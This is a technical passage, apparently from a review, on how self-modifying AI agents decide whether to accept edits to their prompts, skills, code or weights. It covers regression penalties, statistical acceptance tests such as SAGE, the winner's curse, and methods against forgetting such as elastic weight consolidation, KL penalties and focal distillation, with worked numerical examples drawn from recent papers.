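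TRIAGE's formula also depends on tests that neither version can pass. If a candidate gains 30 of the 100 tests and loses 5, its selection score is 0.85 − 2 × 5/60 = 0.68, above the current version's 0.60. Adding 150 difficult tests that both versions fail lowers the candidate's score to 0.34 − 0.17 = 0.17 and the current version's to 0.24, which reverses the decision even though the candidate loses no additional tests. The count w − 2ℓ is 20 in both cases.

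For this reason, the count is usually easier to work with. A designer who thinks one loss is as bad as two missed gains can set λ to 2. To make one loss as bad as r missed gains in TRIAGE's formula, the designer has to set λ = (r − 1)n/N and recalculate it whenever n or N changes. For r = 2 in the 100-test example, λ is 0.6.

### A penalty in the training reward

A system can also learn from a penalty while it is learning to edit itself. Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLMASTER*, train a language model to perform tasks and to maintain its own library of skills. When the model proposes a change to the library, it attempts four related tasks, called probes, with the old library and again with the new one. The reward for the change is

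R = average change in score + 0.3 × (w − ℓ)/4

A failed probe scores 0. A successful one scores 1 plus the share of allowed steps the model didn't use, so a probe that still succeeds but takes more steps than before also counts as a loss. The second term favours changes that help on several probes over changes that help a lot on one. During training, the system keeps a change only if R is positive.

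This treats wins and losses almost equally. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and, after a change, the model fails a probe it used to solve in 20 steps, which loses 1.6 points, but solves a previously failed probe in 15 steps, which gains 1.7. If the other two probes stay the same, the average score rises by 0.025 and w − ℓ is zero. The system keeps the change because the new success took five fewer steps than the lost one.

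The trained system solved 98.7% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 89.9% for the strongest competing method. Removing the whole reward for library changes lowered its performance, but the researchers did not test removing the loss term alone. After training, the check no longer runs and the system keeps every valid edit, so preventing regressions depends on what the model has learned about writing edits.

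### Caps and bans

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) weights gains and losses equally but also sets a hard limit on losses. Its agents work with electronic health records and keep a small library of skills. The system tests each proposed edit to the library on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had passed and half failed. It also reruns the current library on the same tasks, because the library may have changed since the first attempt. The edit must produce a net gain over that rerun, and it must not fail more of the previously passed tasks than the current library does.

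The limit restricts only how many tasks a candidate fails, not which ones. If the current library now fails three of the 18 tasks it had passed, a candidate can fail three different ones and still meet the limit. A designer who cares about particular tasks has to compare the results task by task.

Moll and colleagues did test what the limit contributes. On a benchmark called MedAgentBench, the model gpt-oss-120b gave these average results:

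| Acceptance rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Net gain and no increase in regressions | 88.8% |
| Net gain only | 81.8% |
| Fixes only, ignoring regressions | 80.2% |
| No rule; every edit goes through | 63.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a rule that ignores regressions where there was no rule before. The hard limit adds another 7 points over net gain alone, but the evidence for this is moderate because each ablation had only three seeds and the full system's standard deviation was 5.8 points. The hard limit was also compared only with λ = 1, and untested values such as λ = 2 or 3 might have done just as well.

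In another indirect test, Wang and colleagues compared the plain average with a version of their rule that uses the paired counts but leaves out the statistical test. Final scores were 6.2 points higher with the paired counts, on average, across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With λ = 1 and no cap on ρ, the two rules would have made the same decisions, because w − ℓ is positive exactly when the average rises. If chance doesn't explain the difference, it must come from a λ above 1, the cap, or both. They don't report the values they used, so a designer can't copy the setting or tell which part mattered.

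Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, come close to banning regressions completely. When an agent fails, it writes itself a new rule. The system then tests the rule by replaying up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions that scored well on at least some measures. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1. The rule must improve the measure it was meant to fix by at least 0.05 in one failed session, and no replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more on any measure, however large the improvement elsewhere.

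Replay accepted 420 new rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed the problem that prompted them but made something else worse. So one in three of the 631 rules that fixed their own problem failed the protection check. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the agents behave somewhat randomly and 0.05 is a small margin. Others were large, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion.

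A strict test gives little protection if it checks few cases. If a new rule harms 10% of the situations that the agent used to handle, a random sample of two has only a 19% chance of including at least one harmed case. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the system couldn't replay sessions, so it used a weaker trial with no protected cases and rejected nothing.

Agents with the Self-Healing Harness scored higher overall than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from rejecting harmful rules.

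### Which useful changes each form blocks

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. These are realistic numbers to use when choosing between soft and hard forms of the penalty.

The table below applies five rules to four candidates, one of which has the counts above. For simplicity, the current version passes 60 of 100 tests in every row, and the rules with a cap or a ban also require the average to rise.

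| Candidate | Plain average | w − 2ℓ | TRIAGE's formula | Cap of 10% on ρ | No losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 wins, 8 losses | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 15 wins, 12 losses | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 7 wins, 6 losses | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 3 wins, no losses | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The cap blocks the candidate with 35 wins, by far the best on average, because it breaks two more tests than the cap allows. Large redesigns often combine many gains with several losses like this. The cap also accepts the candidate that breaks six tests for a net gain of one. A subtracted penalty weighs losses against gains, so it accepts the first candidate and rejects the second. However, a large enough gain can offset any loss the penalty covers. A ban prevents this, but the only candidate it accepts in the table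 gains just three tests.

With w − λℓ, the typical Darwin Gödel Machine edit would fail for any λ above about 1.17. Rejecting it may sacrifice very little progress. Edits changed the score by only 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2, and simulations in the paper suggest that picking the best results from largely random changes could explain the system's rise to 50%. Keeping the exceptional edits matters more. An edit two standard deviations above average gains about nine tasks overall. If it breaks six tasks and repairs 15, it passes with λ = 2 and fails with λ = 3.

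For most systems, a sensible starting point is w − λℓ with λ around 2, plus a ban covering only the few tests whose loss no gain could justify. A cap on ρ is a useful extra safeguard, particularly when the current version solves few tasks. Wang and colleagues use both a penalty and a cap. The evidence doesn't establish a best value of λ, so the designer will probably need to adjust it.

### How a badly set λ shows in the record

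To adjust λ, a designer needs a record of w, ℓ, n and N for every candidate, including the rejected ones. Under w − λℓ, each candidate with losses has a break-even weight of w/ℓ. If w/ℓ is greater than 1 but no greater than λ, the candidate fails with the penalty but would have passed under the plain average. These rejections are worth reviewing closely, because λ is too high if the people who rely on the system would have wanted most of those changes.

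Other signs of a high λ are a score that stops rising, accepted edits that almost never break anything, and rejected edits with many wins and few losses. A regression rate of zero is not enough to show success, because a rule that rejects every edit also produces it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rate was zero in 13 of 20 combinations. Final scores rose in all of them, so the rule was still accepting useful edits.

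When λ is too low, many accepted candidates lose nearly as many tasks as they gain. The same tests may pass in one round, fail in the next and pass again later, as each edit undoes part of the last. The average score can keep rising even as the system fails more and more tasks that an older reference version passed.

The record should also include the reason for each rejection. Tayebati and colleagues separated the 211 rules that harmed a protected case from the 172 that never fixed their original problem. Changing λ can't help with the second group, which needs better proposals. If most rejections belong to the first group, the designer can check whether the losses were serious or ask the system to narrow the edit. Moll and colleagues use narrowing when their best candidate causes a regression. The model rewrites the skill so that it applies in fewer situations, and the system keeps the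 revision only if it scores higher.

The designer can also rerun the recorded decisions with other values of λ without new tests. If every value from 1.5 to 4 gives the same decisions, the exact choice hardly matters. The results are reliable only up to the first decision that changes, because after that the system would have been a different version and would have proposed different edits.

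## Telling a real loss from chance

The counts w and ℓ usually come from one attempt by each version at each test. If the same two versions ran again, some wins and losses would change, because agents do not behave the same way every time.

### Why identical versions get different results

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's output is. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest word, but an agent's results can still vary between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, ran one coding model on the same 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, once alone and once with a simulated user who commented only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had the same results, but on 113 tasks (11.5%) one run passed and the other failed. With another model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) had different results in the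 two runs, and the pass rate on one project went from 60% to 25%.

Small differences between runs grow over a long task. A web agent that words one step differently may click a different link and never see the page it needed. The website may also have changed between runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of one web agent can disagree on many tasks and still have almost the same success rate, because the gains and losses cancel out. Averages vary too. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, has components that run after the diagnosis and can't affect it. When its developers removed them one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients, accuracy still changed by 1 to 2.5 points.

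These flips affect a regression penalty more than an average, because the penalty counts only changes from pass to fail. Suppose a version passes 60 of 100 tests and 11.5% of its results flip between runs, half in each direction. Rerunning it unchanged produces about six apparent losses among the 60 passes, a regression rate ρ of nearly 10%. An exact copy of the current version would exceed a 10% cap on ρ about a third of the time.

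### Testing both versions on the same tests

If two versions take different tests, one may score higher because its tests were easier. Giving both versions the same tests removes that source of error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance of the measured difference as

(d − Δ²)/N,

where N is the number of tests, d is the share of tests on which the two versions disagree, and Δ is the true difference between their pass rates. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

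In the running example of 100 tests, the candidate gained 15 and lost 12, so d is 0.27 and the measured gain is 3 points. The standard error is √((0.27 − 0.0009)/100), or 5.2 points. With a separate set of 100 tests for each version, it would be 6.9 points. Pairing helps most when a change affects few tasks. If the versions disagreed on only 10 tests, the standard error would be about 3.1 points.

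Pairing doesn't remove the randomness of the runs. A gain of 3 points with a standard error of 5.2 is weak evidence of a real improvement. If wins and losses were equally likely, at least 15 of the 27 disagreements would be wins 35% of the time.

### The optimizer's curse

Many systems generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck, so it is too high on average, as is the highest score among past versions. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse.

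Hu and Tang work out its size under simple assumptions. Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of s, and each measured gain also contains an independent chance error with a standard deviation of e. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and on average only the fraction s²/σ² of the winner's lead over the other candidates is real. With s = 3 points and e = 5 points, that fraction is 26%:

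| Number of candidates | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 16 | 10.3 points | 2.7 points |

Generating more candidates does find better ones, but it increases the error in the winner's score faster than it increases the real gain.

Hu and Tang then measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round, the system wrote four new instructions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed set of tests. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tests and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new instructions were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so keeping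 anything with a higher score gave the system many chances to accept a harmful change.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a test of SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's written skills and keeps any edit that raises the average validation score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, SkillOpt proposed 20 edits and accepted one, which raised the validation score by 0.8 points. In a simulation where no edit had any real effect, the best of 20 edits appeared to raise the score by a median of 5.9 points, so the 0.8-point gain was no evidence of improvement. On 500 new questions, the accepted edit lowered the score by 6.2 points. It told the model to include qualifying phrases, which made its answers too long for the grader.

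The best score among several candidates can reflect a real improvement. In the same study, an optimizer called GEPA tried three candidates on competition mathematics, and the best gained 6.0 points in validation. Chance alone produced a gain above 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations, and the candidate still gained 4.4 points on new problems.

The winner's curse can also create false regressions. The current version was selected because it scored best, and some of that score was probably luck. A system that compares a new candidate with those stored results will mistake some of the current version's luck for lost capability. The remedy, as with a record score, is to run the old version again.

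### How SAGE decides

Wang and colleagues built SAGE to deal with hidden losses and lucky scores in the same acceptance rule. It runs both versions on the same validation tests, counts w and ℓ, and accepts the candidate only if it meets three conditions:

- **Net gain:** w − λℓ is above zero.
- **Evidence:** a statistical test gives a p-value below a chosen level α.
- **Cap:** the regression rate ρ is at most a chosen limit τ.

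The statistical test ignores ties and looks only at tests where the versions disagree. Let q be the true probability that the candidate wins such a test. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −λ, so the expected value of one disagreement is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is positive only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ), the break-even share. More than half of the disagreements must be wins when λ = 1, and more than two thirds when λ = 2.

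The p-value is the probability of getting at least w wins if the true share were exactly at break-even:

p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w].

Bin(m, q) is the number of successes in m independent trials, each with success probability q. For eight wins and no losses at λ = 2, every disagreement has to be a win, so p is (2/3)⁸ = 0.039. Other cases show how quickly losses weaken the evidence:

| λ | Wins | Losses | p | Below 0.05? |
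|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.36 | No |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 0.35 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.039 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.075 | No |
| 2 | 35 | 8 | 0.026 | Yes |

The candidate with three wins and no losses passed all the rules in the previous section, but three wins are too few to show that it is better. With λ = 2 and α = 0.05, a candidate needs 8 wins if it has no losses and 12 if it has one. On a set of 20 tests, this requirement would block almost every modest improvement.

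Anyone implementing SAGE should correct a misprint in Wang and colleagues' formula, which has "> w" where it should have "≥ w". As printed, the formula gives p = 0 for any candidate without losses, so a single win would be enough to pass. Wang and colleagues also write that it gives p = 1 when the versions never disagree, which is true only with "≥".

### What SAGE's results establish

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's own acceptance rule on five benchmarks and four language models. SkillOpt proposed the edits in both cases, with the same number of proposals and tokens. With the model DeepSeek-V4, SAGE lowered the regression rate from 36.5% to 0% on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA, a set of business questions. On SearchQA, where the rate was already low under SkillOpt's rule, it fell only from 4.8% to 3.7%. Across all 20 combinations of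 benchmark and model, SAGE's final scores were on average 8.73 points higher than those under SkillOpt's rule. Of this gain, 6.20 points came from the paired counts, as mentioned earlier, and 2.53 from the statistical test.

The scores are better evidence than the regression rates. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they counted regressions on the validation tests that SAGE uses to make its decisions or on separate ones. If they used the validation tests, the rates are low partly because SAGE selects edits that break few of those tests.

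The paper also doesn't report how many edits SAGE accepted. It must have accepted some in the seven combinations where the regression rate was above zero, but in the other 13, a rate of zero could mean that it rejected everything. SAGE's higher final scores don't settle this, because they are compared with SkillOpt's final scores and the paper doesn't give the starting scores. SAGE could have scored higher by keeping the original skill while SkillOpt made it worse, as happened on HotpotQA. For that to explain the LiveMath result, where SAGE led by nearly 15 points with DeepSeek-V4, SkillOpt would have had to make the skill much worse, so a few large improvements without regressions are at least as likely an explanation. In four independent runs, SkillOpt's looser rule accepted only one to three of 20 edits, so SAGE may well have accepted very few.

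As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, SAGE controls the error rate of each comparison but not of a whole run. If a system tests 20 worthless candidates on fresh tests at α = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same tests makes the true chance harder to calculate, and picking the best of several candidates before testing it makes a false acceptance more likely.

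A statistical acceptance rule may make better individual decisions without producing a better system after many rounds. In a preregistered experiment, Hu and Tang tried one rule that chose a candidate on half the tests and confirmed it on the other half, and another that adjusted scores for expected luck. Neither gave better final results than accepting any higher score, possibly because a lucky version's inflated score is hard to beat once that version is in place, which makes even the simple rule strict. Hu and Tang used much smaller models than Wang and colleagues and measured accuracy rather than regressions, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

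### Dividing the allowed error among attempts

The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires statistical evidence that a change is beneficial, rather than the proof that the original Gödel machine needs. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability that, over the whole run, the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement.

The system can use development tests freely to find a promising candidate. It then freezes the candidate, sets the allowed error for the next attempt, and compares the candidate with the current version on a new random sample of confirmation tests. Attempt number k gets an allowed error of

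α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

These amounts add up to less than δ, however many attempts there are. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the middle terms cancel, and the total after K attempts is δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is also less than δ. Failed attempts also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

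With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the standard of evidence rises as follows:

| Attempt | Allowed error | Wins needed if there are no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 18 |

Wu and colleagues tried twice to improve an image classifier. Each time, they trained three new versions from the current one, chose the one that did best on development images, and tested it on 25,000 confirmation images drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on the confirmation images, and the system adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on the confirmation images it got 401 right that the current version got wrong, and 405 wrong that the current version got right, so the system kept the current version. The apparent gain had come from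 choosing the best of three, or was at least too small to confirm.

This procedure is not a regression penalty, because the first candidate won 3,941 images and lost 954, and its losses counted only against the average. To protect particular abilities, a designer can divide the allowed error in the same way but use SAGE's test with λ above 1 and keep the cap on ρ.

Dividing the allowed error among attempts also reduces power, the chance of accepting a change that really helps. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a useful change had a 28.7% chance of passing at an allowed error of 0.05, but only a 4.6% chance at the smaller error allowed on the tenth attempt. The system that divided the error performed worse in the end than one that used 0.05 every time. It made fewer false acceptances, but nearly all of the difference came from changes with no effect, which do no harm.

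Their other main simulation suggests that fresh confirmation tests matter more than shrinking the allowed error with each attempt. When the system relied on eight screening tests alone, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With confirmation tests, none of the 2,000 runs did, whether or not the allowed error shrank. Confirmation took about eight to nine times as many test comparisons.

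### Why the unchanged version has to run again

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, let a language model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights between sessions of simulated household work. In each session it diagnosed its failures, wrote edits and compared each edited copy with the unedited version. Over four sessions it kept one edit, which reduced how often it reasoned until it ran out of tokens without choosing an action.

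The researchers then ran the edited and original agents on household tasks that neither had practised, 48 times per task, using the same random seeds for both. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the original 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). Before editing anything, the agent had completed 46.1% of a set of practice tasks. Comparing the edited agent with that stored score would have made it look slightly worse than the original.

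In 15.5% of the matched pairs of attempts, the edited agent succeeded where the original failed, and in 11.9% it failed where the original succeeded. These losses equal 29% of the original's successes, but the 11.9% can't be read as the share of attempts that the edit caused to fail, because two runs of the original agent would also differ. If each attempt were a random draw with a 41.6% chance of success, 24% of pairs of original runs would be gains and 24% would be losses. The true figure is probably lower, because some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard.

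To estimate how much of the 11.9% is chance, the designer has to run the original agent against itself. The two runs should use different seeds, because an identical copy with the same seeds may repeat its actions. Sharing seeds between the original and edited agents helps much less once the edited agent writes one different word and the two attempts start to diverge. If the original lost 10% of pairs to itself, most of the 11.9% would be chance. If it lost 3%, the edit would account for much of the loss, and the designer could look for the tasks it broke.

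Even averages for single tasks can mislead. The edited agent did worse than the original on 29% of tasks, but with 48 attempts by each agent, the standard error of the difference on one task is about 10 points. With eight attempts each, it is about 25. Fan and colleagues moved to 48 attempts after an earlier test with eight, in which almost all the variation between tasks was noise from random seeds.

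The agent itself encountered the optimizer's curse in the fourth session. An edit seemed to raise the completion rate in its small practice tests, but the gain disappeared on 256 tasks it had no access to, and the agent withdrew the edit.

### Variation from one self-modifying run to another

Careful testing of two finished versions shows which is better, but not whether the same process of self-modification would produce an equally good version next time. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with two web agents that save lessons from each task and use them in later ones. The researchers ran each agent three times from the beginning and compared the results with an agent that had no memory.

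The spread between runs was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with a memory method called ReasoningBank. Three runs are too few to measure any one of these spreads well, and both memory agents are compared with the same baseline. Still, memory could plausibly widen the spread, because early luck affects what the agent saves, and what it saves affects every later task. In one case, an agent estimated a travel distance with a formula because the map site hadn't loaded. The shortcut sometimes gave a correct answer, so the agent saved it. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the shortcut afterwards.

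Task order also mattered. In the usual order on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the early tasks are mostly easy. ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory in that order, a difference small enough to be chance. In random order, it scored 4.5 points below that agent. A designer who tests only in the usual order could approve a memory system that makes the agent worse for real users, whose requests don't arrive from easiest to hardest. Several complete runs with shuffled tasks give a better estimate of what the process will do.

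When the goal is only to compare two versions, the agent should start every test with the same saved memory and discard anything it learns during the test. Otherwise, what it learns in one test can affect its result on the next.

### "No loss detected" and "no loss"

A comparison that shows no significant loss may have used too few tests to detect one. In the 100-test example, the measured change is a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 5.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 13.

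To find a drop of size Δ, a designer needs roughly

N = 6.2 × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

tests. The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a drop of 5 points, Δ is 0.05, and the number depends heavily on how often the versions disagree:

| Design | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Same tests, versions disagree on 10% | about 240 |
| Same tests, versions disagree on 20% | about 490 |
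| Same tests, versions disagree on 27% | about 660 |
| Separate tests, pass rates of 60% and 55% | about 1,200 for each version |

With only 100 tests and 27% disagreement, the designer would miss a real drop of 5 points about three times out of four. The numbers in the table apply to each group of tasks the designer wants to check separately, so checking ten skills to this standard takes ten times as many tests.

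Running the same tests several times is an alternative if the goal is to protect only those tests. Suppose 11.5% of results flip between identical runs, as in *WatchPoint*. Three runs of each version on 100 tests are then enough to detect an average drop of 5 points on those tests, but they provide much less evidence about similar tasks outside the set.

A designer can save effort by rerunning only the tests that the candidate seems to have lost. The designer should run both versions on those tests several more times and count only the new results, because the old results determined which tests were chosen. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system that edits agent harnesses, reports such a rerun after a validation score fell from 20 to 19 of 50 tasks. The rerun confirmed that one task was really broken. The run records were more informative than the score, because they showed an error in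 13 of the 50 tasks.

The acceptance rule can also require evidence that the candidate has not caused a serious loss. Fan and colleagues' agent used a weaker rule. It could keep an edit if the targeted failure had clearly decreased and the share of completed tasks had not clearly fallen, with "clearly" meaning by more than two standard errors. With 256 tasks, the standard error was 2.1 points, so a measured drop of 4 points would have passed. The edit it kept gained 3.9 points. A stricter rule would accept an edit only if every value in the confidence interval was better than the largest tolerable loss. If the candidate is no better or worse than the current version, showing that it has lost less than 5 points takes about as many tests as the table gives for finding a 5-point drop.

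A candidate can also show no losses in testing and still have some. If it passes all 60 tasks in a random sample of those the current version reliably solves, it could still fail up to about 5% of all such tasks, at 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of the few tests that can block a candidate on their own, such as freezing a stolen card. Ten passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 passes in a row.

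## Protecting capabilities when the weights, memory or skills change

An acceptance rule tests a finished candidate. This works well enough for prompts and code, because if a harness edit breaks something, the system can often find the line responsible and remove it while keeping the rest. But a single training update changes a large number of weights that many abilities share, and nobody can pick out the changes that did the damage. The system can restore its stored weights, but then it also loses what it has just learned. When a memory or skill library is full, the system must drop or merge an existing entry to add a new one, and a test afterwards comes too late to influence which entry goes.

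Designers can instead apply a penalty while the system is making the change, to help it learn the new task with little harm to old ones. They can't directly use a count of tests the system used to pass and now fails, because ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a smoothly varying score responds, and the count changes in jumps. Researchers therefore penalise something they expect to accompany lost abilities, such as changes to important weights, changes in the model's outputs, or departures from the old model's right answers.

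### Moving important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After a network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ\*_i)².

L_B is the loss on task B. Each θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ\*_i is its value at the end of training on task A, and F_i is its importance to task A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for more important weights. Near a minimum of the loss on task A, the terms ½F_i(θ_i − θ\*_i)² add up to an estimate of how much that loss has risen. The penalty weight λ therefore has no units. With λ = 2, one unit of estimated old-task loss counts as much as two units of new-task loss.

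The importance F_i of weight i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in that weight. Training already calculates the derivatives needed to compute F_i. EWC keeps one importance value per weight, so it ignores effects that appear only when several weights move together.

Two weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose both start at 0, the best setting for the old task, where the old loss is ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²). The first weight is 100 times as important as the second. The new task needs the two weights to add up to 2, and its loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)². Different penalties lead to these results:

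| Training on the new task | θ₁ | θ₂ | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Same stiffness for both weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| EWC with λ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, training moves both weights equally and damages performance on the old task. A penalty of equal strength on both weights, set here to allow the same loss on the old task as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), prevents most of the damage but also most of the learning. EWC barely moves the weight that matters to the old task and learns the new task mainly by changing the other one. It moves the weights further overall than unpenalised training does (1.96 units against 1.41) but does about a twenty-sixth of the damage.

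Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Making all the weights equally stiff protected the old task but left little room to learn the new one, while networks trained with EWC learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 to 1, where 1 meant at least human level. Without EWC, an agent's total score across the ten games stayed below 1. Agents trained with EWC learned several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

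Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the decade-old digit experiments in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting than with unpenalised training, and slightly slower learning of new tasks. Experiments on digits don't show how well the method works for a language model whose old abilities nobody can list.

### Changing the outputs

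A designer can also ignore the weights and penalise changes in what the model produces:

L(π) = L_new(π) + λ × average over prompts x of KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)], summed over possible outputs y.

Here π₀ is the earlier model, π is the new model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that π produces output y for prompt x. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. It grows quickly when the new model rarely produces an output that the earlier model often produced. The penalty weight λ is how much each unit of divergence adds to the training loss.

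Prompts from old tasks are the natural choice, but a language model has too many old tasks to sample properly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that divergence measured only on the new task predicted how much a model would forget elsewhere, which partly avoids this problem. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new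 task but lost far more of the old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The researchers argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training because it can strengthen only answers the model already gives with some probability. Among the many ways to solve a task, it therefore settles on one near the old behaviour, whereas supervised answers can pull the model far from it. Another possible explanation is that the model also learns from wrong answers during reinforcement learning. To test this on the science questions, the researchers removed the wrong answers from reinforcement learning and added some to a method that learns from outside data. Neither change affected forgetting much, which depended instead on whether the model learned from its own attempts.

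The researchers tested this more directly in a toy experiment. They trained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then on the digits alone. An answer counted as correct if it had the same parity as the digit shown, so the network could label a 4 as a 2. Among all perfectly correct labellings, they calculated the one with the lowest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

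KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% for the language models. This is good evidence that the divergence works as a warning sign during training, but weaker evidence for the penalty formula, because the reinforcement learning runs deliberately had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't explain why a larger change on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

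### Preserving right answers

A KL penalty treats the old model's mistakes as worth keeping. *Positive-Congruent Training* has a remedy called focal distillation, which adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

Σ [α + β × 1(old model right on example i)] × ½‖φ_new(x_i) − φ_old(x_i)‖².

The function 1(…) equals 1 if the old model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The vectors φ_new(x_i) and φ_old(x_i) contain the scores the new and old models give to every possible answer. All examples get a weight of α, and examples the old model got right get an extra β. Both weights are in units of training loss per unit of squared score difference. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the sum, which would reward differences between the models, so implementations should omit the sign.

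Two networks with the same design and training data had almost equal error rates on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but on 6.44% of all test images the newer one was wrong where the older one had been right. Focal distillation cut this figure to 2.35% and raised the new network's error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight in training to the examples the old model got right cut the figure only to 5.72%, and on a set of plant and animal photographs the same method raised it from 7.77% to 11.07%. Focal distillation probably does better because it passes on the old model's full set of scores, including which wrong answers were close.

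That work dates from 2020 and concerns image classifiers. Later methods have the same aim. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models reduces newly introduced errors as much as averaging their predictions, without the computation needed to run them all. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the old model's margins, meaning the difference between the right answer's score and the highest score among the other answers.

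A self-modifying system could apply focal distillation to saved tasks it has solved. Those tasks should be separate from the protected set used to judge the candidate. Otherwise, training can preserve the answers to the tests while related abilities decline.

### Counting what training made a model forget

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count losses question by question, since remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. Most of their tests are multiple-choice, so a model can lose a question it had only guessed. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random, and that guesses before and after training are independent. Random guessing alone should then turn this share of all questions from right to wrong:

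F_chance = [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after),

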